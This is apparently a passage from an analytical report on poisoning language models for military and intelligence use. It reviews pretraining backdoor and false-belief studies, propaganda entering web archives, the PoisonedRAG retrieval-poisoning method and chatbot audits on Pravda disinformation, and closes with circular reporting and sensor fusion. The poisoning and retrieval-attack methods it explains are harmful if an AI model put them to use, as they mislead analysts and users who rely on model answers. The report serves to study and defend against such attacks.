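In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more text for larger models, up to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) for the largest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text. For the two smaller sizes, they also varied the amount of clean data. Each configuration was trained three times, for a total of 72 models.

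The poisoning was meant to make the model produce random text when a prompt contained a chosen trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher for less probable text. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at all four model sizes, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data.

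The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage of the training data in two other experiments. In one, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers trained an existing chatbot model further to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the second attack.

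In its summary, Anthropic calls the planted behaviours "low-stakes" and says that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours. It also says that attackers are limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their text into a training set. The gibberish models did not go through post-training, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate an attack that survives a realistic version of that stage.

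Later work has partly filled this gap. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes backdoors planted in models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters that operate a computer by typing commands. Poisoned material made up 0.1 percent or less of the initial training data, and the backdoors survived full post-training on clean data. These models are small, but the planted behaviour is closer than gibberish to what a military would worry about.

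Dormant backdoors are hard to find by testing. In the German experiment, phrases that resembled the trigger usually did not cause the switch, so a tester who guessed almost correctly would probably have missed the backdoor. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned models of up to 7 billion parameters to produce gibberish when given a trigger. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean models did.

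### Whether 250 documents can implant a false belief

Souly and colleagues did not test whether 250 documents could make a model state a specific claim, such as that a certain port is a naval base. Popular accounts often shorten their result to the claim that 250 documents can corrupt what a model says. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), states that this number is enough to "compromise the answers" of very large models. A reader could take this to mean that 250 web pages would make a model repeat the claim about the port.

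A false claim about a real port is probably harder to plant than a response to a made-up trigger phrase. The phrase appears almost nowhere else in the training data, so nothing else there contradicts the poisoned text. The false claim has to compete with every accurate description of the port, and the attack works only if the model repeats the claim in answers to ordinary questions, without a trigger.

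Researchers have separately tested whether poisoned data can give models false beliefs. They use "belief" in a narrow sense, which *Layer of Truth* (2025) defines as a model's preference between a true and a false continuation of the same prompt. Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted false comparisons, such as the claim that California is larger than Texas, and the effect survived post-training. But their poisoned text made up 0.1 percent of 100 billion training tokens, roughly 240 times as much text as in the 250 documents. They chose this amount in advance, so a smaller one might also have worked.

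Other experiments train an already trained model further on false text. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), implanting a fact typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 synthetic documents, and less plausible facts needed more. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 40 false facts. The belief rate was 8 percent with one document per fact, 28 percent with 100 and 32 percent with 500, so documents beyond the first 100 added little.

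Some results point the other way. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted short texts that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. At the lowest dose, their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) chose the favoured company in 63.7 percent of tests, compared with 52.5 percent for a clean model. That dose comes to about 520,000 tokens, not much more than the 250 documents contained. However, post-training cut the difference from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3. A preference between two manufacturers is also easier to shift than a well-documented fact, because the poison doesn't have to overcome a single correct answer.

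Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, got a false story into a model's answers with only 100 passages. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Legal action had been taken against 183 people, but police had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers further trained an existing model on a small body of text that included 100 passages based on the misleading posts. The model then mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training, although ten of the twelve prompts never mentioned arson. When asked for a public briefing, it repeated the claim in seven of nine answers, the highest rate for any type of request.

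The experiment was small, and its three training runs gave quite different counts, but it shows that the number of documents is not the only thing that matters. The 100 passages made up 1.76 percent of a short, late round of training, whereas 250 documents in an initial training set would be mixed with billions of others and followed by post-training. Instilling a false belief could take more or fewer than 250 documents, depending on how plausible the claim is, how much text contradicts it, and when the model trains on it.

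Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether a planted belief affects decisions. They trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each false capital. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8 percent of tests. The researchers then applied a fixed rule to the models' yes-or-no answers to pick a capital from eight cards. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on the truth. Yet overall accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, partly because mixtures of true and false answers led the rule to a third, unrelated city. An analyst who looked only for the planted falsehood would miss those errors.

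### State propaganda in a public web archive

All these researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. A real attacker has to get it there through the open web, often via Common Crawl, a public archive that copies roughly 2 billion web pages a month. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies 97 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training collection.

DFRLab searched the archive for material from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites whose pages have also turned up in chatbots' web searches. It found 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, though 40,000 pages would be only 0.002 percent of a single monthly release. DFRLab expects the material to skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, but the audit could not test this.

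The researchers tested whether archived propaganda had reached Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model with public parameters. They gave it the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it continued with the rest. They had to use older material because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed. DFRLab describes the model as about two generations behind the leading systems.

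The model reproduced one article almost word for word. The Russian state broadcaster RT had published it in January 2023 to promote a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year. This is strong evidence that the article was in the training data. But a model can reproduce a text without presenting its claims as true in other answers, so this doesn't show that the model would repeat the story as fact when a user asked about the laboratories. It also doesn't show that RT wrote the article for machines.

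In 2023, Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages from "Reliable Russian News", a site run by Doppelgänger, another long-running Russian operation. The researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising their wording.

The Chinese network Glassbridge was mostly ineffective because its sites load their articles through JavaScript, code that runs in the visitor's browser. Common Crawl saves pages without running that code, so it archived them without the article text. Press releases on the same sites did not depend on JavaScript, and the model reproduced one of them, about a Chinese documentary on the Iraq War, nearly verbatim.

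Graf and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the odds that text planted in the comment sections of other people's websites would reach a model's training set. Comments appeared on 3.4 percent of the archived pages they sampled. About 72 percent of the simulated comments survived when software extracted the text from the page, and 5.5 percent of those passed the filters for language and quality. An attacker who tried a random page would therefore have about a 0.13 percent chance of getting a comment into the training set. At that rate, the attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the set. A state could attempt this with automated accounts. The estimate covers only one developer's filters.

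Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies. The behaviour that Souly and colleagues planted with so few documents may therefore be among the easier ones to remove.

### How public data reaches military models

An armed force can be exposed to Common Crawl through a model that a company trained on it. Training a large language model from scratch is so expensive that militaries mostly start with one a company has already built, as with the chatbots on GenAI.mil and Claude in Maven. Any poisoning that got past the company's filters and survived post-training would come with the model.

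Exposure to poisoned data is likely to vary by supplier and by language. DFRLab considers smaller developers and makers of open models more vulnerable because they rely more on public archives and filter them less strictly. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker can fill a larger share of the available text in a language with little material online. An intelligence service may need a model most for such languages, because few of its analysts can read them.

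Image models can inherit poison in a similar way. Developers commonly train a network on a large public collection of photographs and then adapt it to a special task with a smaller set of images. Hershkovitz warns that the adapted model may retain poisoned features from the first stage, even if every second-stage image is genuine. Public datasets can also change after people have checked them. Some consist only of a list of web addresses, so whoever takes over an expired address can replace the original picture. Attackers have also uploaded models under names similar to those of legitimate ones, hoping developers will download the wrong copy.

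Hershkovitz still describes poisoning attacks on deployed language models as largely theoretical. The military examples in the INSS report are invented to illustrate the methods. Shaza Arif's 2025 article in The Forge also uses an invented scenario, in which poisoned training data makes a sonar model worse at telling friendly ships from hostile ones.

### When a closed system learns from the field

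An adversary can poison a model that a military trained entirely on its own data if the military later updates it with data from operations, because the enemy chooses much of what the sensors record. Suppose that a drone photographs an inflatable howitzer, an analyst confirms the label "artillery", and the picture goes into the next training set. The model then learns to classify inflatable guns as artillery. If the analyst recognises the decoy and labels it correctly, the same picture improves the model. But analysts may have the least time for labelling during heavy fighting, when new data arrives fastest.

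Small updates also give each false example more weight. The bushfire experiment suggests that a few passages may be enough when they make up a noticeable share of a late round of training. A unit that updated a language model weekly on captured documents or local news could unintentionally create similar conditions.

Shared training among allies adds another risk. In federated learning, each country trains a copy of a common model on its own secret data and sends back only the changes to the parameters. A central server combines the changes and distributes the new model to them. This protects secrets, but it also prevents the partners from inspecting one another's data. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation*, describe how an infiltrated member could add false claims to its local data and spread the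 resulting errors through the alliance. They present this as a possible threat and report no experiment. They also write that the US Department of Defense is exploring federated learning with allies, which is a much earlier stage than using it for live intelligence.

### Whether only full retraining repairs a poisoned model

In several experiments, further training weakened or removed behavior that had been planted in a model. These results contradict, as a general rule, DFRLab's claim that once harmful content is in a model's parameters, "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain". In the German-switching test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. In Graf and colleagues' models, post-training removed most of the planted preference, and more of it in the larger models. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that a backdoor meant to switch off a model's safety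 training did not survive post-training.

The same study also supports DFRLab's position, since its gibberish backdoor survived post-training and worked on up to 100 percent of prompts. "Unlearning" methods try to remove the influence of chosen examples without retraining the model from scratch. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of unlearning, cites tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which existing methods often failed to remove the planted behaviour, even though the researchers gave the software an exact list of the poisoned examples, which a real defender would seldom have.

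A poisoned model can also pass a factual check after retraining and still be only partly repaired. When Tian and Rizoiu retrained their poisoned models on true statements, the models again gave the right capitals, but the decisions based on their answers did not fully recover.

Full retraining works only if the developer leaves the poison out. A developer who can't identify the poisoned documents may train the new model on them and plant the backdoor again. Sometimes there is a cheaper remedy. If the poison came in through a recent field update, the operator can restore the previous version, if someone kept it. A military that bought its model can switch to another supplier's, although both suppliers may have trained on the same public archive. Short of retraining on data known to be clean, a defender has no reliable way to show that a dormant backdoor is gone. DFRLab's claim is more accurate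 in that sense, but it is too strong if it means that only retraining can reduce the effect of poison.

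## Planting false documents for models to retrieve

To poison retrieval, an attacker only needs to place a false document where a model will find it when someone asks a relevant question. An attacker who poisons training data instead has to get text past a developer's filters, wait for the next model and hope that the planted claim survives post-training.

### How software chooses the documents

Suppose that an analyst asks, "Which unit holds the Karsk bridge?" The retrieval software has already turned every document in its collection into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents what the document is about. A neural network called an encoder computes these lists, and its training gives texts on similar subjects similar numbers. The software turns the question into an embedding too, and scores each document against it:

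S(Q, T) = f(Q) · g(T)

Here Q is the question, T is a document, and f and g, which may be the same, are the encoders for questions and documents. The dot means that the software multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. It then fetches the documents with the highest scores, perhaps the top five, and passes them to the language model with the question.

This formula measures how closely a document matches the question, not whether it is true. "The 5th Brigade holds the Karsk bridge" and "The 5th Brigade has left the Karsk bridge" may get nearly the same score because they are about the same subject in nearly the same words. An attacker can write a false page as a direct answer to the question, and it may outscore an accurate drone report that identifies the bridge only by grid coordinates.

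Web search engines also use other signals, such as how many sites link to a page, so a new page with no reputation is less likely to appear in their results. But marketing firms already work on this problem for ordinary clients. Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, counts more than 50 companies in generative engine optimisation, the business of getting a client's material into AI answers.

After the software fetches a false document, the model may still disregard it because it contradicts the other documents or what the model learned in training. A planted document therefore works only if the software fetches it and the model gives its claim as the answer.

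### The PoisonedRAG experiments

Engineers call this combination of searching and writing retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) gave the first clear demonstration that an outsider could corrupt such a system. They took a collection of 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia and 100 questions with short factual answers. For each question, they had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer, and they planted five short texts that supported it. In the main test, the imagined attacker could not see the collection or try out the search software or the language model.

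Each planted text consisted of a question followed by a false passage meant to make the model answer it wrongly. The researchers asked GPT-4 to write each passage in about 30 words. For the question of who runs OpenAI, the passage described Tim Cook moving there from Apple as chief executive. They gave the passage alone to a language model and rewrote it if the model didn't produce the wrong answer. Getting a passage that worked took fewer than two attempts on average. They included the question so that the text would closely match it and be retrieved.

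With these five texts among 2.68 million, GPT-4 gave the attacker's answer to 97 percent of the questions. The rates for all eight models ranged from 88 to 97 percent.

Zou and colleagues also tested the pasted question and the false passage separately. Texts containing only the question filled all five places in the search results but produced the wrong answer just 3 percent of the time. False passages without the question took about half of the places and produced the wrong answer 69 percent of the time. On a second Wikipedia collection, the software fetched almost all of the false passages even without the question, and the attack always worked. For some questions, then, an attacker may not need to guess the analyst's exact words.

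These rates come from conditions that favoured the attacker. The software fetched five texts and the attacker had planted five, so the model received almost nothing else. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the attack works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among those fetched. An attacker who can place only one document in a search that fetches 50 is in a much weaker position, and some defences exploit this by voting across documents. The attacker also has to know roughly what the question will be. The models tested, including GPT-4, are several generations old, and current ones may handle contradictory documents better.

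The attacker could plant the texts by editing Wikipedia, publishing a website or recruiting an insider. An earlier study cited by Zou and colleagues estimated that malicious edits could reach 6.5 percent of Wikipedia documents. The experiment resembles a search through a military unit's own files more than a web search, because documents in a private collection may not be ranked by reputation. An analyst could also add planted texts unknowingly by uploading a batch of captured papers or local news without reading each one.

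### Two audits of the Pravda network

The best-known case on the open web is Pravda, the pro-Kremlin network whose pages also turned up in Common Crawl. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, its roughly 150 sites published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, mostly copied from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials. Researchers who suspect that chatbots are the network's real target call the practice "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with text so that large language models will repeat it, either because they trained on it or because they found it in a search.

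NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Moscow-based Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33 percent of their answers, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. They identified the story as disinformation in 48 percent and were inconclusive in 18 percent, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots with millions of propaganda articles*. All ten repeated false claims from the network, and seven cited its articles directly, Gizmodo reported. Sadeghi and Blachez concluded that Pravda was deliberately infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve.

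In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported much less alarming results. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 percent) supported a false claim, and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site. Just four of those 34 used the site to support the claim. Another ten presented it as one of several "conflicting reports", which still gives a propaganda site too much credit.

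They attribute chatbots' citations of Pravda to data voids, which are subjects with so few reliable documents that unreliable ones dominate search results.

### Why the results differ

The two teams asked different kinds of question. NewsGuard's audits use neutral prompts, leading prompts that assume the false claim is true, and malicious prompts meant to get around a chatbot's safeguards, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), which describes a later round of the audits. Alyukov and colleagues used plain yes-or-no questions and asked for sources. Five of their questions came from NewsGuard's report, three covered widely debunked claims, such as that NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and five matched very specific Pravda stories.

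One of the five borrowed questions was whether President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. Six of the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested had repeated this story as fact. When Alyukov and colleagues asked about it some weeks later, no chatbot cited a Pravda site. The gentler wording may explain part of this, and NewsGuard's report may have contributed too, because it had by then put a widely read correction online where chatbots could find it.

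Alyukov and colleagues also complain that NewsGuard published neither its full list of prompts nor its scoring rules, and that it did not separate claims the chatbot repeated from those it flagged as disinformation. The last complaint may be partly mistaken, because the breakdown in The Decoder has a separate category for debunked claims. Without the scoring rules, however, outsiders cannot check how NewsGuard sorted borderline answers.

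The Alyukov audit is more transparent, but its 416 answers amount to a smaller sample than they appear to, because repeating a question adds little new information when the chatbot usually gives the same answer. All 34 Pravda citations came from answers to five of the 13 questions, and Copilot accounted for 28 of them. On three questions, it cited Pravda in all eight of its answers. A different choice of questions could have changed the 8 percent figure considerably. The three questions on widely debunked claims produced no Pravda citations, while the five very specific questions produced them in 12.5 percent of answers.

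Citing Pravda and repeating a falsehood were also largely separate problems. Gemini never cited a Pravda site, yet it gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. It may have found the claims on other sites, learned them in training or made them up. Alyukov and colleagues say they cannot rule out invention, although they think it unlikely that several chatbots would invent the same thing. NewsGuard's figure has a similar weakness, because Pravda copies its material from elsewhere and a chatbot that repeats a Pravda story may have found it at another source.

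NewsGuard's result is therefore good evidence that chatbots in early 2025 often failed on these stories, at least when some of the prompts were hostile, but weak evidence that Pravda caused the failures. The Alyukov result suggests that plain questions on well-covered subjects rarely lead a chatbot to Pravda, but 13 questions are too few to estimate a general rate. Neither team measured how often real users encounter such answers. The German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots cited Pravda in only two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

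### Whether anyone is grooming the models on purpose

Alyukov and colleagues argue that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered it. This is a reasonable argument that Pravda isn't targeting data voids precisely. But a network that publishes millions of articles a year will fill some gaps in coverage without looking for them.

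The evidence of intent is stronger than the evidence of effect. Pravda's sites have no search function, scroll badly and contain obvious mistranslations, which suggests that human readers are not their main audience, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive and propagandist in Moscow, telling Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". In 2026 Bloomberg reported on leaked Russian plans for a project aimed at Germany. One document claimed that the project had created 200,000 web pages and set a goal of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles.

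Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, so a planner's claim to have trained a chatbot needs independent confirmation.

False claims can also reach a model through pages that cite the site where they first appeared. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda sites cited in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the corrections that X users attach to posts. A chatbot that avoids Pravda may still retrieve a Wikipedia article that relies on it.

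### Later tests with newer chatbots

In the year before NewsGuard's report of September 2025, the share of chatbot responses with false information on news topics rose from 18 to 35 percent, according to Axios, even as the models improved. Part of the rise may have come from chatbots refusing fewer questions. In 2024 most of them declined many questions about news and politics, which kept false claims out of those responses.

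In January 2026, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, on ten false claims about topics in the news. The chatbots repeated them more than 28 percent of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The claims did not come specifically from Pravda, so the lower rate than in the March 2025 audit does not show that the network had lost influence.

In a more open test that July, researchers asked the six most used chatbots in the United States, all with web access, about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. Each story was the subject of one neutral question and one that assumed it was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR counted muddled answers as failures, so completely false answers made up only part of the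 remaining quarter.

By NPR's measure, the chatbots also failed less often than ordinary search results. AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than either, although Google's summaries debunked most of the stories. This comparison matters for an armed force deciding whether to let staff use a chatbot, because the alternative is often a search engine.

One failure in the NPR test shows how a model can treat a planted source as genuine. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in French hospitals had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point. Le Point had never published it, but pro-Russian sites and Russian state media had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

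Results also depend on which operation researchers study. The think tank Demos tested five leading models on material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian influence operation. Miller, who co-wrote the report, says that 16.6 percent of 3,000 answers served the operation's purpose. Another 30.9 percent discussed its claims without warning that the source was sanctioned or illegitimate. An audit that counted only false answers would miss this second group.

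### Data voids in wartime

The most worrying recent figures come from a test that focused on data voids. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, which both searched the web, about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. Each model repeated the false or contested claim in about 70 percent of 128 answers, according to GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026).

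Many of those answers named the source or added a warning. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48 percent of the answers that repeated it, or about a third of all its answers. Claude did so in 28 percent, or about a fifth of all its answers. Claude retrieved more pages per answer than Mistral, including more from Russian state-aligned and sanctioned sites, but drew its answers from fewer state-linked ones. Some of Claude's searches left no citations, so GDI had to infer the sources from the wording of the answers. GDI chose questions likely to cause trouble, so its figures are a poor guide to everyday use. They do show that newer models with web access can still fail badly when reliable documents are missing.

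This happens, for example, on a closed front. GDI asked models whether Russia had taken Volnoye, a village in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region. Russia's defence ministry had announced its capture, which GDI says never happened. Mistral gave a different answer each of the eight times it was asked, ranging from a plain yes to a statement that it had no evidence of a capture. Claude attributed the claim to the ministry and added that every report it had found came from Russian state media.

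GDI explains the lack of mainstream coverage by saying that Russia had not taken the village. An analyst could not safely infer that from the lack of coverage, because few journalists can reach a small village on the front line and they might also miss a real capture. Until independent evidence appears, the only detailed reports may come from the two armies, both of which have reasons to mislead.

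In censored regions, a government suppresses independent reporting and fills the resulting void with its own. In a Nature study cited by NPR, language models answered questions about China's government and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. An analyst who asks in the local language, hoping to learn more about events there, may therefore get an answer closer to the government's position. Most of the audits of Russian disinformation would not detect this because their questions were in English.

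Small countries can have thin coverage even without censorship. A journalist at the Estonian newspaper Postimees asked ChatGPT why Aivo Peterson, whom Centrum.cz describes as a Russian agent in Estonia, had been charged with treason. ChatGPT repeatedly answered questions of this kind with links to the Russian state news agency TASS. Armenia is another case. Two questions about supposed American biological weapons there produced 12 of the 34 Pravda citations in the Alyukov audit. NewsGuard (2025) reports that Russian propagandists spread 18 false claims about Armenia's government in nearly 14,000 posts and articles during 2025, and that leading chatbots repeated some of them. A deliberate campaign can therefore coincide with a data void, where it needs less material to dominate the results.

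Breaking events create voids in reliable information that last only hours or days. Just after an explosion, a false account may be the only one available, and a chatbot with web access can retrieve it before any journalist has checked it. Audits tend to miss this stage because they usually start from claims that someone has already debunked. In the NPR test, every chatbot rejected the false premise that Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had shelled in June. But NPR collected the answers in mid-July, when reliable reports were already available, so the test was easier than it would have been an hour after the shelling.

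Alyukov and colleagues think that ordinary users will rarely run into such problems, because they arise only when someone asks a very specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards fail. But such questions are a large part of an intelligence analyst's work. An analyst may need to know which battalion is in a village or whether a fuel depot still operates, and often asks because no reliable published answer exists. An enemy can guess many of these questions from the course of the war. A handful of false pages about one depot could then make up most of what a search finds, while the same number of pages about the war as a whole would be far outnumbered by genuine reports.

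Blocking known propaganda sites may not solve this. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Without the list, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and with it they appeared for only one. A similar number of answers still agreed with the false claim (10 and 13), although the sample was too small to be conclusive. Other sites may have carried the same claims, and removing a false page does not supply the reliable report that was missing.

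None of these audits tested a military system, and an analyst has some advantages over the public. A recent satellite image can show whether a depot is burning, but not whether a general has lost the trust of his officers. Chatbots can also find evidence that an analyst would miss. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR about false claims that had been corrected only in Turkish, and the chatbot had found the correction.

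## How one falsehood comes to look like many independent reports

An analyst who searches for a fuel depot and finds five reports that it has closed will probably trust the claim more than if they had found one. That is reasonable if five people went and looked, but if one person made the claim and four others copied it, the extra reports add no evidence. Circular reporting is the mistake of treating one original claim as independently confirmed because it returns by several routes.

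*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) treats sources as independent only if each gathered its evidence separately. Two reporters who each visited the depot are independent, even though they describe the same event. A newspaper that reprints an agency story is not independent of the agency, and neither is a website that paraphrases the story.

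Much ordinary news is copied without any intent to deceive. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* that 18.9 percent of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the matching pairs they examined resulted from news agency stories, shared ownership or licensing deals. Propaganda networks such as Pravda add copies in bulk.

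### How much each report should count

Bayes' rule gives the correct change in confidence when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false:

odds after the report = odds before the report × P(report | true) / P(report | false)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the report would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. For several reports, the ratios multiply:

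final odds = initial odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

This multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent given the truth, meaning that someone who already knew whether the depot had closed could not use one report to help predict the next. Honest witnesses who looked separately meet this condition because their reports agree only because of what they saw, whereas copies fail it because they would agree even if the claim were false.

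Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, the claim about the depot has a 1 percent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 99, and each report is five times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the odds to 5 to 99, or about 5 percent. Three reports treated as independent raise them to 125 to 99, or about 56 percent. Five raise them to 3,125 to 99, or about 97 percent. If all five reports repeat one origin, the probability should still be about 5 percent.

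The correct ratio for a second report takes the first one into account:

LR₂ = P(R₂ | R₁, true) / P(R₂ | R₁, false)

A website that reprints everything will reprint the first report whether or not it is true, so its reprint doesn't change the odds that the report is true. A reprint from an outlet that checks stories and drops those it finds to be false does raise those odds.

Many sources fall between full independence and pure copying. Two analysts who measure the same blurred photograph make separate judgements, but the blur may mislead both. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for measurements whose errors follow a normal distribution, have the same variance and share a correlation ρ. Together, k such measurements are worth

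k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, ten measurements are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two.

Analysts can also discount reports too much. If the five reports about the depot were independent, an analyst who dismissed four as copies would stay at 5 percent when the evidence justified 97 percent.

### The same error in sensor fusion

Fusion software usually stores an estimate as a value and a variance, which describes how far the value is likely to be from the truth. When it averages two independent estimates with the same variance P, the result has variance P/2, because some of the errors cancel. If the second estimate is a copy of the first, the errors are identical and nothing cancels, but software that assumes independence will still record P/2. *State Estimation* (2026) uses this case to show how fusion can overstate precision.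 For example, a ship's position with a typical error of 100 metres would appear accurate to 71 metres.

The error can grow further when two systems take turns sending each other their latest estimates. Suppose two stations each locate a parked vehicle with a typical error of 120 metres, and each fuses every message it receives as if it were new information. The station that receives the tenth message would calculate an error of 10 metres, although neither station had taken another measurement. Even if the two original measurements were independent, the correct figure would be about 85 metres.

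Overlap between sensors can be hard to see. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), two data streams may rely on the same map, or one may already contain measurements from the other. Engineers can include the correlation in the calculation if they know it, but they often don't know it. It is easy to assume wrongly that the streams are independent, and Geist and Blumenthal warn that wrong assumptions in fusion software lead to wrong conclusions, however capable its users are.

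Engineers devised covariance intersection for cases in which the correlation is unknown. It combines estimates x_A and x_B as follows:

P⁻¹ = ω·P_A⁻¹ + (1 − ω)·P_B⁻¹

x = P·[ω·P_A⁻¹·x_A + (1 − ω)·P_B⁻¹·x_B]

P_A and P_B are covariance matrices, which extend variance to several dimensions, such as east–west and north–south. The inverse P⁻¹ measures precision. Ordinary fusion adds the two precisions in full. Covariance intersection instead takes their weighted average, with a weight ω between 0 and 1 that the software sets to minimize the final uncertainty.

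Because the weights add up to 1, two copies can never count as more than one estimate. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates that each have a variance of 1. Ordinary fusion would give a combined variance of 1/2, but covariance intersection keeps it at 1. The method works for any number of estimates, so adding more copies doesn't lower the variance either. Covariance intersection can still benefit from sensors with different strengths, such as one that is more accurate east–west and another that is more accurate north–south. However, it wastes information when the estimates really are independent.

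Covariance intersection removes the false confidence that comes from repetition, but it cannot correct a false estimate. Its guarantee holds only if no input understates its own error, according to *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023). A spoofed ship signal breaks this condition. Its stated error may be 100 metres when the ship is 20 kilometres away. Given two copies of that signal, the method returns the same false position and the same stated error. Given the spoofed position and a true one, with equal variances and weights, it returns a point halfway between them, 10 kilometres from the ship, still with a stated error of 100 metres. Software needs a separate check to detect that the two inputs contradict each other.

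### Curveball and the sources that seemed to confirm him

American intelligence agencies made a similar mistake before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, without any AI. In October 2002, they stated with "high confidence" in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had biological weapons. Investigators concluded after the invasion that Iraq had probably destroyed its stocks in 1991. In 2005, a US commission traced the error largely to one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had invented a story about mobile factories for biological agents.

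A foreign intelligence service questioned Curveball and would not let the Americans speak to him. It passed his statements to the US Defense Intelligence Agency. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the agency circulated almost 100 reports from him, all of which depended on his honesty.

Three other people had each provided one report about mobile facilities, and the estimate attributed its judgement to multiple sources. One of the three took back his claim in October 2003. Another was connected to an exile group called the Iraqi National Congress. The Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it had not recalled his report or attached the notice to it. By July, analysts were using the report again, and it contributed to the October 2002 estimate and to Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003.

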